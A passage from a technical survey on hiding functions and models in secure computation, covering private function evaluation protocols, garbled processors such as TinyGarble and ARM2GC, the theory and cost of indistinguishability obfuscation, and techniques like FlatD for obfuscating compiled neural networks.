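The firm obtains one of the pairs by oblivious transfer, so the hospital does not learn which. If the firm chose to swap the labels, it XORs M ⊕ s with s ⊕ r′ to get M ⊕ r′ for the first output, and gets L ⊕ s′ for the second in the same way. This swaps the labels without revealing either one to the firm.

The full network has three parts. The first spreads out the labels and places dummies after each one that feeds several gates. The second overwrites the dummies with copies of the label before them, and the third moves everything to its final place. The firm then adds its own masks and returns the result. The hospital removes its masks but not the firm's, so it cannot recognise its own labels. The hospital then garbles every gate as a NAND gate, so there are no gate types to hide. While evaluating, the firm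 uses its masks to convert each output label into the input label for the next gate.

This last step could reveal the hospital's data to the firm. The firm has one mask for the first label of a pair and another for the second. If the first label always stood for 0, the firm could learn the value on the wire by seeing which mask opened a row. The hospital therefore shuffles each pair at random before the pair enters the network. The two parties later undo the shuffle together, and each knows only one share of the bit that records whether a pair was swapped.

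A circuit of g gates has N = 2g gate inputs, so the network needs 2N log₂ N − N + 1 switches, which is about 42,000 for a thousand gates and 82 million for a million. Each switch needs one oblivious transfer (OT). Public-key operations are slow, but OT extension produces any number of transfers from a small fixed number of them and many fast operations, such as hashes.

Mohassel and Sadeghian count 8g log₂(2g) + 5g + 2 symmetric-key operations, or about 172 million for a million gates. That is roughly half of what the garbler needs for a universal circuit with the constant 5, at four operations per table. The advantage disappears if a transfer takes three operations instead of two, which raises the total to about 255 million, and the universal circuit has the constant 3, which lowers its count to about 240 million.

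The two-party protocol takes a fixed number of rounds. In the multi-party version, the parties evaluate the gates one after another, so they need one round per gate. If a round took 10 milliseconds, a million gates would mean almost three hours of waiting.

### Rewiring the labels with homomorphic encryption

Katz and Malka remove the logarithm. Their protocol also has the hospital garble and the firm evaluate, but it connects each gate input to its source directly, with no switches in between. It needs three messages:

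1. The hospital draws two labels, s⁰ and s¹, for every circuit input and gate output, and sends them in encrypted form.
2. For each gate input, the firm takes the encrypted labels of the wire that should feed it. It picks random numbers a and b and computes encryptions of a·s⁰ + b and a·s¹ + b. It returns the results gate by gate.
3. The hospital decrypts them, uses them as the input labels of each gate, garbles all gates as NAND gates, and sends the tables with the labels for its own data.

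The firm can now evaluate the circuit. Given the label s on a wire, it computes a·s + b for the gate that the wire feeds and uses the result to open a row. It never learns the wire's other label, so it cannot open a second row.

An example with arithmetic modulo 11 shows why the hospital does not learn the wiring. Suppose one wire has the labels 3 and 7, and the firm picks a = 2 and b = 4. The hospital decrypts 10, which is 2·3 + 4, and 7, which is the remainder of 2·7 + 4 = 18. But another wire with the labels 2 and 5 would have given the same two numbers if the firm had picked a = 10 and b = 1. Every possible source wire has one choice of a and b that gives these numbers, and all choices are equally likely.

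A circuit of a million gates has two million gate inputs, so the firm must produce four million encrypted labels and the hospital must garble a million gates. Both numbers grow in proportion to the circuit's size. But every encrypted label needs public-key operations, and for years researchers believed this made the method slower in practice than universal circuits.

| Method | Who evaluates | Rounds | Main work for a million gates |
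|---|---|---|---|
| Universal circuit under Yao's protocol, constant 3 | Either party | Constant | 60 million garbled tables |
| Mohassel and Sadeghian, two parties | Function owner | Constant | 82 million switches, a million garbled gates |
| Katz and Malka | Function owner | Three messages | 4 million encrypted labels, a million garbled gates |

Holz tested the belief by implementing Katz and Malka's protocol, the first implementation of any PFE protocol with linear complexity. A version with lattice-based encryption ran faster than the best universal-circuit system of 2019 for circuits of about 100,000 gates or more. A version with elliptic curves sent less data than universal circuits at every size. Universal circuits have since become smaller, so the lattice version probably now overtakes them at a higher gate count. But the size of a universal circuit includes a logarithmic factor that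 keeps growing with the number of gates, which favours Katz and Malka's protocol for large circuits.

Universal circuits keep one practical advantage because they are ordinary public circuits. They run under any secure computation protocol, with two or more parties, and get whatever protection that protocol offers against malicious parties. The basic versions of both rewiring protocols assume that everyone is semi-honest. Zero-knowledge proofs can be added to Katz and Malka's protocol to protect against malicious parties, but Katz and Malka doubt that the result would beat a universal circuit.

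### A processor as the public machine

Turning a program's loops and branches into a circuit means copying out every repetition. A processor avoids this by reusing the same circuit. *TinyGarble*, by Songhori, Hussain and colleagues, does the same with garbled circuits. To add two 1,024-bit numbers, it garbles a one-bit adder 1,024 times and passes the carry bit's label from each run to the next. The garbler still makes fresh tables for every run, as Yao's method requires, but neither party has to store the whole circuit.

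They then garbled a complete processor with the MIPS instruction set, which is simple, well documented and supported by standard compilers. The function owner compiles its program and enters the machine code as its private input. It garbles the processor once for every step, and the input owner evaluates the garbled processor and receives the result. The processor has one memory for the program and another for the input owner's data, each with room for 64 words of 32 bits.

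One of their test programs compares two lists and counts the places where they differ. Whenever it finds a difference, it adds 1 to a counter in register 10. That single instruction passes through the garbled processor as follows:

1. Fetch. The program counter holds the address of the instruction, but only in the form of labels. The circuit cannot go straight to that address, because the evaluator would see which instruction comes next. It runs through all 64 words of the program memory and selects one under encryption, which takes 2,016 tables.
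2. Decode. A control unit derives from the instruction what the rest of the processor should do. The circuit selects register 10 from among 32 registers in the same way as it selected the instruction.
3. Execute. The circuit computes an addition, but also a shift, a multiplication and every other operation that the processor knows. A selector then keeps the sum and discards the rest. The data memory also runs through all its words, although this instruction does not use it.
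4. Write-back. The circuit writes the sum to register 10 and gives each of the other registers its old value again. The program counter moves to the next instruction.

The evaluator performs the same operations for every instruction and sees only fresh random labels, so it cannot tell an addition from a jump. The whole step takes 598 kilobytes of data and 12,755 tables, about 400 times the 32 tables that a 32-bit adder alone would take. Data memory takes the most tables, more than a third of the total before the design software merges the parts, followed by the registers.

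The program takes up to 286 steps to count the differences between two lists of 31 entries, which is about as many as the data memory can hold. That comes to about 170 megabytes.

The work of a full scan grows with the size of the memory. Selecting one 32-bit word out of a million takes about 32 million tables, roughly 2,500 times as many as the entire small processor. Oblivious RAM avoids the full scan by storing the data shuffled and encrypted and moving items after each access, so an observer of the physical addresses cannot tell which item the program used. The work per access grows much more slowly than the memory, roughly as a power of the logarithm of the memory size.

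*Secure Computation in the MIPS Machine* describes a system of this kind. It fetches instructions and loads and stores data through oblivious RAM, and runs a garbled universal circuit for the arithmetic in each step. Programmers can use any language that compiles to MIPS and can run existing programs unchanged. Hiding the address of an instruction is useful even if both parties know the program, because a branch can depend on secret data, and the next address would then reveal that data.

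### What still shows, and what a smaller processor reveals

Before they start, the parties in TinyGarble have to agree on the instruction set, the processor circuit, the maximum number of steps, and the memory locations for the data and the result. These, along with the sizes of the two memories, are part of the side information Φ(f).

The processor has to run for a fixed maximum number of steps. In the list-comparing program, a pair of equal entries takes eight steps and a pair of unequal ones takes nine, because only unequal pairs reach the instruction that adds 1. If the processor stopped as soon as the program finished, the running time would reveal the number of differences. Songhori and colleagues end the program with an instruction that jumps to itself, which uses up the remaining steps without changing the result.

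Even the maximum number of steps can be informative, like the number of gates in a circuit. A program for a neural network spends most of its steps multiplying weights by values and adding the products, so a competitor could estimate the number of weights from this maximum unless the function owner added empty steps.

The function owner can save tables by removing unused instructions from the processor. The list-comparing program never multiplies, so its processor could omit the multiplier, which accounts for 1,792 of the 14,997 tables in the separate parts, or about 12%. But the processor circuit is public, so an input owner would see that the multiplier was missing. They would then know that the program has no multiply instruction, and would be unlikely to take it for an ordinary neural network. Removing the multiplier would also rule out most of the functions that the firm in the opening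 example might want to hide.

*GarbledCPU* (Songhori, Zeitouni and colleagues, 2016) moved the garbled MIPS processor into hardware and offered three modes. In public mode both parties know the program, and in private mode only the function owner does. Semi-private mode gives up some of the function's privacy for speed, for instance by restricting the processor to fewer instructions. HWGN², a later hardware accelerator for neural networks, also builds on a garbled MIPS processor. Figures for such processors are comparable only if they refer to the same mode, because public mode does not hide the function.

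### Why ARM2GC is fast

The difference is largest in ARM2GC, a garbled processor that uses the ARM instruction set. Songhori, Riazi and colleagues (2019) report in *ARM2GC* that the processor is 156 times as efficient as earlier ones. They achieve this with SkipGate, an algorithm that leaves out every gate that does not need encryption.

SkipGate treats the machine code as a public input p. The processor computes f(a, b, p), where a and b are the parties' private data, and SkipGate reduces this to a smaller circuit for that one program. In each step, both parties check what they know about the inputs of every gate:

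- If both inputs are public, each party computes the output itself, and no table is necessary.
- If one input is public, the gate often disappears. An AND gate with a public 0 always outputs 0, and with a public 1 it passes on its other input unchanged.
- If both inputs are secret but carry the same label or opposite labels, the gate also simplifies. The XOR of a secret bit with itself is always 0.
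- If the inputs are secret and unrelated, the garbler makes a table as usual, unless the output has no effect on the result.

Skipping one gate can make others unnecessary. If a selector's setting is public, the parties know which input it will discard, and they can drop all the gates that served only to compute that input.

If both parties know the program and have reached the instruction that adds 1 to register 10, they know its address, register and operation. Fetching and decoding it then need no tables, and selecting register 10 means following a known wire. The shifter and the multiplier can be omitted because the selector will discard their results. Only the adder is left, and since one of its inputs is the public number 1, the instruction needs about 30 tables instead of 12,755.

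Almost all of this saving disappears if the program is secret. The word read from program memory then consists of secret labels, as do the control signals, the register numbers and the next address, so nearly every gate has secret, unrelated inputs. Songhori and colleagues state that both parties know the machine code, and that garbling the gates that handle it would not make the data more private. ARM2GC is fast because it gives up function privacy, so its figures can't be used to estimate the overhead of PFE.

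It suits weight privacy because the program then multiplies and adds in an order everyone knows, and the parties garble only the arithmetic.

### The scale of present networks

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the computation needed to hide a whole neural network. The network performs at least one multiplication and one addition for each weight. The MIPS processor's multiplier and a 32-bit adder together need 1,824 tables. On the private processor, the same work takes at least five instructions: load the weight, load the value, multiply, fetch the product and add. A universal circuit would need 3 log₂ n times as many gates as the network itself, which has about 2,300 for each weight.

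For a network with a million weights, each used once, and 32 bytes a table, this gives:

| Method | What stays hidden | Tables per weight | Data for one prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct circuit | The weights | 1,824 | 58 gigabytes |
| Private garbled processor | The program, except its number of steps and memory size | 64,000 | 2 terabytes |
| Universal circuit | The circuit, except its size | 215,000 | 7 terabytes |

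The figure for the processor is far too low because it assumes a memory of 64 words. With a million weights, every load would require either a full scan of a million words or oblivious RAM. A public architecture avoids this problem because both parties know which weight comes next. Shorter numbers would lower the figures in all three rows, while a network that uses each weight many times, as image classifiers do, would raise them.

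A million weights is very few by present standards, and many language models have several billion. With seven billion weights, even the direct circuit would need about 400 terabytes for one pass through the network, and the private processor would need at least 14 petabytes.

Homomorphic encryption and mixed protocols can handle the multiplications with much less data than garbled tables, but they rely on a known sequence of layers. A function owner who wants that efficiency usually has to publish the architecture and can hide only the weights.

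## Program obfuscation: definitions, limits and cost

In private function evaluation, the function owner takes part in every prediction, whether it garbles a circuit, supplies labels or runs the model itself. A firm that wants to avoid this could try obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that others can run it but not understand it. The hospital would install the obfuscated classifier and run it on any patient, as often as it liked, without contacting the firm again.

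### Who has to help with each input

A hospital with a garbled circuit depends on the firm, which must supply new labels for every run. This is inconvenient, but it lets the firm count the hospital's queries, charge for them or stop answering. An obfuscated program contains everything the hospital needs, so the firm can't do any of this.

Reusable garbling lies between the two. The firm garbles its circuit once and the hospital uses it for many patients, but the firm still has to help encode each input. The construction by Goldwasser and colleagues works roughly as follows:

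1. The firm encrypts its circuit f under a secret key k and obtains a ciphertext E.
2. It issues a functional-encryption key for the function "decrypt E with k and run the result on x".
3. For each patient, the parties encrypt the pair (k, x). The hospital applies the function key to this ciphertext and learns f(x), but nothing else about k or x.

The function key may reveal its function, but this is harmless because the function contains only the encrypted circuit E. The size of an input's encoding grows with the circuit's depth (the length of its longest chain of gates), not with the number of gates. The scheme is secure under the learning with errors (LWE) assumption, which states that nobody can efficiently solve large systems of linear equations in which every equation contains a small random error.

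The scheme still uses one-time garbling. The course notes *Lecture 10* explain that the evaluator first computes f(x) under homomorphic encryption, then uses a single-use garbled circuit to decrypt that result and nothing else. Goldwasser and colleagues call this token-based obfuscation because the evaluator holds a scrambled program but needs a token from the program's owner for each input.

| | Number of inputs | What the firm does for each one |
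|---|---|---|
| Yao's garbled circuit | One | Garbles the whole circuit again and supplies labels |
| Reusable garbled circuit | Many | Helps encode the input |
| Obfuscated program | Unlimited | Nothing |

### The virtual black box

The most natural definition of a perfectly obfuscated program is that having it is no better than having a sealed box that answers queries. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, turned this idea into a definition, first published in 2001. An obfuscator O takes a circuit C and must meet three conditions:

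- O(C) computes the same function as C.
- O(C) is at most polynomially larger than C.
- For every efficient attacker A, there is an efficient simulator S such that

| Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] − Pr[S^C(|C|) = 1] | is negligible.

The attacker reads the obfuscated program and outputs one bit, for example a guess at whether the firm's first weight is positive. The notation S^C means that the simulator S can submit inputs to C and see the outputs. It otherwise knows only the size |C|. If the simulator can do as well as the attacker, reading the program's text did not help the attacker.

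Barak and colleagues restrict the attacker's output to one bit because the definition would otherwise be impossible to meet. The attacker could output the obfuscated program itself, and no simulator could match that if the function is hard to learn from its answers.

A virtual black box is easy to make for very small functions. The firm could send a table of its referral rule's answers for all eight three-bit inputs. The table reveals only what eight queries would, so it hides whether the firm wrote the rule with two gates or twenty. But a table for a 100-bit input would need 2¹⁰⁰ rows, which is why the definition limits the size of O(C).

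The simulator in the definition of garbling receives only one output y, whereas the simulator for a virtual black box can request as many outputs as it has time for. Even a perfect virtual black box would therefore protect only the function's description. The definition lets an attacker learn whatever the outputs reveal, and the hospital can now collect them in private and without limit.

### Two programs that defeat every obfuscator

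Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can turn every program into a virtual black box. Their proof starts with two programs that share two random secret strings, α and β, each of them, say, 128 bits long:

C(x) = β if x = α, and 128 zeros otherwise

D(P) = 1 if P(α) = β, and 0 otherwise

C returns β only when its input is α. D takes the text of another program P as its input, runs P on α for a limited number of steps and checks whether the result is β. The proof also requires a dummy program Z, which returns 128 zeros for every input.

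Suppose an attacker receives obfuscated versions of C and D. It can run the second program on the text of the first without understanding either. D's output depends only on what its input program computes, and obfuscation doesn't change that, so the result is always 1. With Z in place of C, the result is 0 unless β is 128 zeros, which has a chance of 1 in 2¹²⁸.

A simulator with two sealed boxes cannot do the same. To get anything but zeros from C, it would have to guess α, and a million guesses have about a 1 in 2¹⁰⁸ chance of success. D returns 1 only for a program that turns α into β. C is such a program, but the simulator can only query C and does not have its text to give to D. Both boxes therefore almost certainly return only zeros, whether the first contains C or Z.

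The definition requires the simulator to output 1 almost always for C and almost never for Z. Since the simulator cannot tell C from Z, no obfuscator can meet the definition for this pair. The attacker succeeds because a program, unlike a collection of answers, is a short text that another program can process.

To extend the proof to a single program, Barak and colleagues combine C and D into one program with an extra input that selects between them. The attacker makes two copies, sets one to act as C and the other as D, and runs the D copy with the C copy as its input.

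Circuits need one more step because their input length is fixed. The D part would have to accept the text of a circuit that contains D itself, and this text is too long for D's input. The solution is a circuit that also outputs an encryption of α and computes on encrypted bits one gate at a time. The attacker can then use it to evaluate the obfuscated circuit on the encrypted α without entering the whole text at once.

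### What the proof rules out and what it leaves open

The result holds even if the obfuscator can take unlimited time, it has to hide only a single bit, and the obfuscated program may occasionally give a wrong answer. For the programs in the final proof, an attacker who has any equivalent program can reconstruct the complete original source code in time roughly quadratic in the equivalent program's running time.

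If factoring large numbers is hard, as most cryptographers believe, the impossibility proof applies even to simple circuits, namely threshold circuits of constant depth. A threshold gate outputs 1 when enough of its inputs are 1, much like an artificial neuron with a step function in place of ReLU. Under that assumption, no general virtual black-box obfuscator exists for shallow neural networks of this kind.

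The theorem does not show that any particular trained network is impossible to obfuscate. Barak and colleagues call their counterexample somewhat contrived, and it relies on a component that takes a program as input and tests it for a secret, which a medical classifier does not have. They leave open whether an obfuscator could exist for a narrower class of useful functions. Functions that an attacker can learn exactly from their outputs can trivially be obfuscated, since the attacker could write an equivalent program anyway.

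Cryptographers have since found obfuscators for some less trivial families. Lockable obfuscation, which is secure under the LWE assumption, handles programs that release a message only if a computation on the input produces a particular secret value. The program C is one of these, so it can be obfuscated on its own, and the attack works only because D is also available to test it. A classifier is very different because it gives an informative answer to almost every input.

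### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker definition that their proof does not rule out, called indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). Hsieh, Jain and Lin (2025), in *Lattice-Based Post-quantum iO from Circular Security with Random Opening Assumption*, state it for two circuits C₀ and C₁ of the same size that give the same output on every input. No efficient attacker may be able to tell their obfuscations apart:

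iO(C₀) ≈ iO(C₁)

The obfuscator must also run in polynomial time and preserve the function exactly.

Rule D from the referral example, x₁ AND (x₂ OR x₃), gives the same answers as (x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₁ AND x₃). The first version has two gates and the second has three, so the firm adds a dummy gate to the first. After obfuscation, the hospital cannot tell which version the firm wrote. But iO does not guarantee that the difference between rule D and rule A is hidden, because they compute different functions. Private function evaluation does hide this difference, apart from what the single output reveals.

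An obfuscator with no time limit can easily meet the definition of indistinguishability obfuscation. *Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) describes one that searches all circuits with the same size and function as the input and outputs the first in dictionary order. Two equivalent circuits of equal size therefore have the same obfuscation. The search takes far too long for circuits of useful size, so the hard part is finding an efficient method.

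Goldwasser and Rothblum showed in 2007 that efficient iO is also the best possible obfuscation. Suppose another obfuscator O hides some secret about a circuit C. The firm adds dummy gates to C until it is as large as O(C). The enlarged C and O(C) also compute the same function, so their obfuscations under iO look the same. Anyone who has O(C) can apply iO to it, so the result cannot reveal a secret that O(C) hides. Applying iO to the enlarged C must therefore hide the secret as well.

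### Why the best possible may hide nothing

"Best possible" is a comparison with other obfuscators, and it offers no protection if all of them fail. The small network from the opening example shows how this can happen:

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + x₂ + 1)
score = h₁ + 4h₂ − 2

The firm could write the same function in other ways. Since 4·ReLU(z) equals ReLU(4z), it could multiply the weights inside h₂ by 4 and drop the 4 from the last line, or put a factor of 2 inside h₂ and another in the last line. It could also swap the two units. With two ReLU units and whole-number weights, exactly six networks give the same score for every x₁ and x₂.

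Suppose an obfuscator can output only networks of this form, and always outputs the first of the six in dictionary order. All six then have the same obfuscation, so this method satisfies the definition of iO perfectly. But the hospital can read the weights of the network it receives. The obfuscator hides only which of the six the firm started from, which does not help the firm.

A real obfuscator can output any circuit, and perhaps some equivalent circuit of moderate size conceals the weights. If so, iO would conceal them too. But if the weights can be read from every equivalent program of that size, iO hides nothing about them. For example, iO can't hide the source code of Barak and colleagues' counterexamples, because anyone can reconstruct it from any equivalent program.

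Cryptographers get strong results from iO by designing programs around this limitation. To protect a secret key, they write a second program that gives the same answers without containing the key, and iO makes the obfuscated versions of the two indistinguishable. A firm with a trained network has no obvious way to write an equivalent program without the weights.

### From the first candidates to well-founded assumptions

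The first candidate for iO for all circuits appeared in 2013. It used multilinear maps, a tool for multiplying many hidden numbers together, and cryptanalysts later broke the assumption behind it. According to the survey in *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026), one line of early constructions turned a program of size s into an obfuscated program whose size grew as s^10.92, before researchers reduced this to s⁵. Even at s⁵, ignoring constant factors, a program of size 1,000 would grow to 10¹⁵.

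The breakthrough on security came from Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*. They proved that iO exists for all circuits of polynomial size if four assumptions hold:

- SXDH concerns bilinear groups, which let anyone add hidden numbers and multiply two of them once. It states that, within each of the two groups involved, nobody can tell whether one hidden number is the product of two others.
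- LWE is the assumption about linear equations with small errors that also supports reusable garbling.
- Learning parity with noise (LPN) also concerns linear equations, but here most equations are exact and a small random fraction contain an arbitrary error.
- The last assumption is that a very simple pseudorandom generator exists. It stretches a short random string into a much longer one that looks random, although each output bit depends on only a fixed number of input bits.

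All four assumptions must hold even against attackers whose running time grows faster than any polynomial. Cryptographers had already studied the underlying problems for other purposes, so the result made it much more plausible that iO is possible. Hsieh and colleagues report that later work dropped LWE, leaving three assumptions.

These constructions all use bilinear maps, which a large quantum computer could break. The risk is greater for obfuscation than for a short-lived protocol, because the hospital keeps the obfuscated program and could wait for such a computer.

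### Lattice-based schemes and attacks on their assumptions

Researchers have tried to use lattice problems such as LWE to build iO that withstands quantum computers. They aim for a weaker form of obfuscation because, assuming LWE, any method that achieves it can be turned into full iO. For a circuit whose table of outputs has a manageable length, the weaker form only has to produce a version somewhat shorter than that table.

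In many lattice schemes, the obfuscator publishes a homomorphic encryption of the circuit, from which anyone can compute an encrypted table of its answers. It also publishes a short hint that decrypts this table and should decrypt nothing else. The hint is dangerous because it may reveal something about the small errors, which must stay secret for LWE to protect the circuit. The security of these schemes therefore depends on the assumption that LWE remains secure even against an attacker who has the hint.

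Cryptanalysts have repeatedly shown such assumptions to be false. In *Counterexamples to New Circular Security Assumptions Underlying iO*, Hopkins, Jain and Lin found counterexamples to the assumptions behind two early lattice schemes. Each counterexample fills in an assumption's details in a way that makes it fail, which does not necessarily break the scheme itself.

The same happened to evasive LWE. This assumption concerns an attacker who has noisy products of a secret matrix with a public matrix B, and a hint that converts them into products with another matrix P. *Witness encryption and null iO from evasive LWE* (2023) describes two known strategies: examining the original products, or applying the hint and examining the result. Evasive LWE is essentially the assumption that there are no other strategies, so if both fail, the encryption is secure. The second strategy includes zeroizing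 attacks, which combine published values so that the large terms cancel and leave equations in the secret errors.

In 2025 three groups published attacks on private-coin evasive LWE, the form of the assumption in which the attacker does not see all the random choices that produced the matrices. Jain, Mathialagan and colleagues presented a simple zeroizing attack that they say rules out every variant of this form. In *Zeroizing attacks against evasive and circular evasive LWE*, Agrawal, Modi and colleagues also attacked forms in which the random choices are public. One of their attacks on these public forms works only with unnatural parameters, but another breaks an assumption that researchers had widely considered safe. Hsieh and colleagues found further counterexamples and proposed their own assumption.

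| Assumption | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Circular shielded randomness | Counterexample by Hopkins and colleagues |
| Homomorphic pseudorandom LWE samples | Counterexample by Hopkins and colleagues |
| Subspace flooding | Broken by a direct attack |
| Private-coin evasive LWE | Attacks and counterexamples from three groups in 2025 |
| Circular security with random opening (2025) | Its designers found no known attack that applies |
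| Equivocal LWE (2025) | Its designers give evidence for it and name targets for attack |

The two newest assumptions are designed to make the hint as random as possible. Hsieh and colleagues publish the random choices that explain certain encryptions of zero. These choices satisfy an exact equation, whereas earlier hints satisfied only an approximate one, and the difference revealed the errors. *Lattice-based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE* (Cini, Lai and Woo, 2025) draws its hints from a publicly known distribution, on the sole condition that decryption works. Both designs avoid the weaknesses behind earlier attacks, but they are too recent for this to be strong evidence of security.

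Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025), in *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete*, show that, given sufficiently strong LWE, it is enough to obfuscate pseudorandom functions, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. This gives designers a narrower target but not yet a scheme. Branco and colleagues note that every current lattice candidate relies on non-standard assumptions, many of them already broken.

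### The present cost

Much of iO's overhead comes from how most schemes build it from functional encryption. The evaluator adds its input one bit at a time, and for each bit it must run the encryption algorithm inside an encrypted computation. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) replaces this step with matrix products. The obfuscator publishes two matrices for each input bit, one for 0 and one for 1, and the evaluator multiplies the matrices that match its input. For a 64-bit input, 128 matrices cover all 2⁶⁴ possible inputs.

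They estimate that this makes the step at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster, but that the step now accounts for less than 10⁻³¹ percent of an evaluation's total running time. Even if all the matrix products together took just one nanosecond, the whole evaluation would take more than 10²⁴ seconds, or about 30 million billion years. Almost all of this time goes into the underlying functional encryption, and Suegami and colleagues say that iO remains far from practical.

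Diamond iO's security is also uncertain because it relies on private-coin evasive LWE and a new assumption called all-product LWE. Suegami (2025), in *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop*, argues that two changes to the construction would prevent the recent attacks. That may be right, since an attack on a general assumption doesn't necessarily break every scheme built on it. But if Jain, Mathialagan and colleagues are right that every variant of private-coin evasive LWE fails, Diamond iO needs a different security proof.

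The team has also written software, and its measurements are among the few available. *The First Steps Toward Practical iO*, a newsletter of the Zero Knowledge podcast, reports that obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take more than six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte program. Four bits allow only 16 inputs, so a table of the answers would fit into a few bytes and hide the circuit perfectly.

The full scheme would need more computing resources than this software, whose omissions Suegami listed in July 2025. The software supported only linear operations on the encrypted data, and it encrypted a fixed key instead of the whole circuit. It also omitted the step that extends the method from functions with random-looking outputs to all circuits. In that step, the obfuscated program XORs its answer with a hash of the input, and the user computes the same hash to recover the answer. Suegami added that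 the chosen parameters might be too optimistic for security.

In 2017, obfuscating the AND of 32 bits took 23.5 minutes and produced 11.6 gigabytes of output. An obfuscated version of the encryption standard AES was estimated to need 18 petabytes of storage and about 272 years for a single evaluation. Private function evaluation with universal circuits had already run AES as a hidden function in 2016.

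Asymptotic results have improved much faster than the software. The 2026 survey cites a construction whose size and evaluation time are quasilinear, meaning they grow only slightly faster than the circuit itself. This holds when there is a short formal proof that the circuits in question are equivalent, and the growth also depends on the proof's length. But quasilinear growth does not limit the constant factor, which can be large enough to make the construction impractical even for a tiny circuit.

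In its roadmap, *Machina iO*, PSE, the Ethereum Foundation group behind the software, set a target of 64 input bits for the third quarter of 2026 and described this as the first practical iO beyond the scale of a lookup table. PSE lists the roadmap as 10% complete and its first task, planned for the first quarter of 2026, as in progress. Sixty-four bits would just fit the two test values from the opening example, stored as 32-bit numbers.

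A small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 6,272 input bits, and a network with a million weights takes about 2.3 billion gates. Hiding that circuit with private function evaluation would require terabytes of data for each prediction. That figure can be calculated from working components, but iO has no comparable components to base an estimate on. Even if the firm could run iO, it would have no guarantee that the obfuscated network conceals its weights.

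## The case for obfuscating machine-learning models

Cryptographic obfuscation requires too much computation for any real network, but firms already put trained models on devices they do not control. Researchers have proposed many ways to disguise such models with less computation. The argument for using them has four premises: a model's value lies in its weights and architecture, anyone who has the program can read them, reading them makes further attacks easier, and obfuscation prevents this with acceptable overhead.

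### The argument and the objections to it

*SLIP-SEC* (Jain, Lokam and colleagues, 2025) regards the parameters of a large language model as valuable property because of the data, computing power and expertise that went into them. *PROTEUS* (Gao, Haghifam and colleagues) makes the same case for the architecture. One of its examples is NASNet, a network designed by an automated search that took thousands of GPU-days.

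Goss, Jackson and Skryzalin (2020) take a different view of the architecture. In *Securing machine learning models*, a Sandia National Laboratories report, they consider a model's description not sensitive until someone combines it with the parameters. That seems right for the many products that use a published architecture. Developers often also start from published weights and train them further on their own data, so only the difference between the public and the private weights is secret.

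It is also doubtful that the value lies in the weights. Jain and colleagues themselves judge a stolen copy by its error on the task, not by how close its weights are to the original's. By that measure, a competitor who trains an equally accurate model on the original's answers has taken everything of value without seeing the weights.

The best-supported premise is that anyone with the program can read the model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues point out in *FlatD* that a compiled network contains everything it needs to run on its own, and they list four tools that rebuild all or part of a network from such a program. Encrypting the file does not solve the problem because, as Goss and colleagues note, the program has to decrypt the parameters into memory to use them, and an administrator can read that memory.

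But this applies only to models that leave their owner's machines. Goss and colleagues call restricted access the first line of defence, and a firm that keeps its classifier on its own server gives the hospital no program to read. Jain and colleagues reply that economic pressure increasingly drives owners to run models on less secure devices. The firm must therefore weigh the cost of running its own servers against the risk of theft.

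Gao and colleagues argue that knowing a model's architecture helps an attacker infer the weights and even training data. With a working copy, the attacker can also compute which small change to an input would fool the model. Goss and colleagues give the example of a spammer who alters a malicious attachment until the filter accepts it. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) adds that the weights can reveal personal data from the training set.

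Goss and colleagues counter that most machine-learning models are learnable almost by definition. An attacker can work out the parameters of a linear model with n inputs from only about n queries. Even with perfect obfuscation, the attacker can query the program without limit, so the benefit depends on how many queries extraction takes.

The last premise concerns efficiency. Kalavasis and colleagues call obfuscation a very powerful tool for protecting models, and they require the obfuscated program to be about as efficient as the original. Goss and colleagues see a dilemma because cryptographic methods need too much computing power and the faster alternatives cannot stop a determined adversary. iO still needs too much computing power in 2026, so their first point holds. Their second depends on how well the faster methods resist attack.

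### Flattening a compiled network

A deep learning compiler turns a trained network into a stand-alone program, with separate functions for operators such as convolution, ReLU or softmax. These functions are easy to recognise. Zhang and colleagues compiled two image classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet50, and found that their softmax functions had almost the same instructions and the same control-flow graph, which maps the order in which blocks of instructions can run. A decompiler can identify each operator by comparing its function with known examples. Several decompilers need to do this before they can recover the rest of the network.

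FlatD makes this comparison harder. It extends an older technique, control-flow flattening, which cuts a function into blocks and puts them all under one dispatcher. Each block ends by writing a number to a variable, and the dispatcher uses the number to choose the next block. Nested loops, which are typical of matrix calculations, then look like a flat list. But an analyst who sees that block 0 writes a 7, and that the dispatcher sends 7 to block 5, can redraw the original graph. FlatD therefore adds three steps:

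1. It hashes each number together with a secret 32-bit value, the salt, which the program computes only when it runs. The dispatcher works with the hashes, so the numbers in the blocks no longer match anything in it.
2. It replaces the dispatcher's visible list of destinations with an encoded table of addresses. The program decodes an address and jumps to it.
3. It copies the dispatcher into every block, which removes the central loop.

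Zhang and colleagues ran two existing decompilers, BTD and LibSteal, on a small digit classifier and on VGG16. Without compiler optimisation, the tools identified the following shares of the operators:

| Program and tool | No protection | Ordinary flattening | FlatD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier, BTD | 100% | 92% | 50% |
| VGG16, BTD | 100% | 97% | 41% |
| Digit classifier, LibSteal | 100% | 58% | 25% |
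| VGG16, LibSteal | 100% | 41% | 9% |

With full optimisation, BTD still identified more than 60% of VGG16's operators. Across ten compiled networks, FlatD multiplied the running time by 1.3 to 2.8 and enlarged the code by 13% to 22%. The predictions on 10,000 test images did not change.

Both decompilers are older than FlatD, so the experiment does not show what an attacker who expects FlatD could achieve. Such an attacker could run the program and record the jumps, because the program must compute the salt to work. Zhang and colleagues mainly aim to stop people who read the program without running it. They suggest making the jumps depend on a hash of the code, so that a program modified for observation would probably crash, but they have not built this.

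FlatD also leaves the connections between operators, the operators' settings and the weights unprotected, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. If Goss and colleagues are right that a model is sensitive because of its parameters, FlatD at most delays the theft of those parameters.

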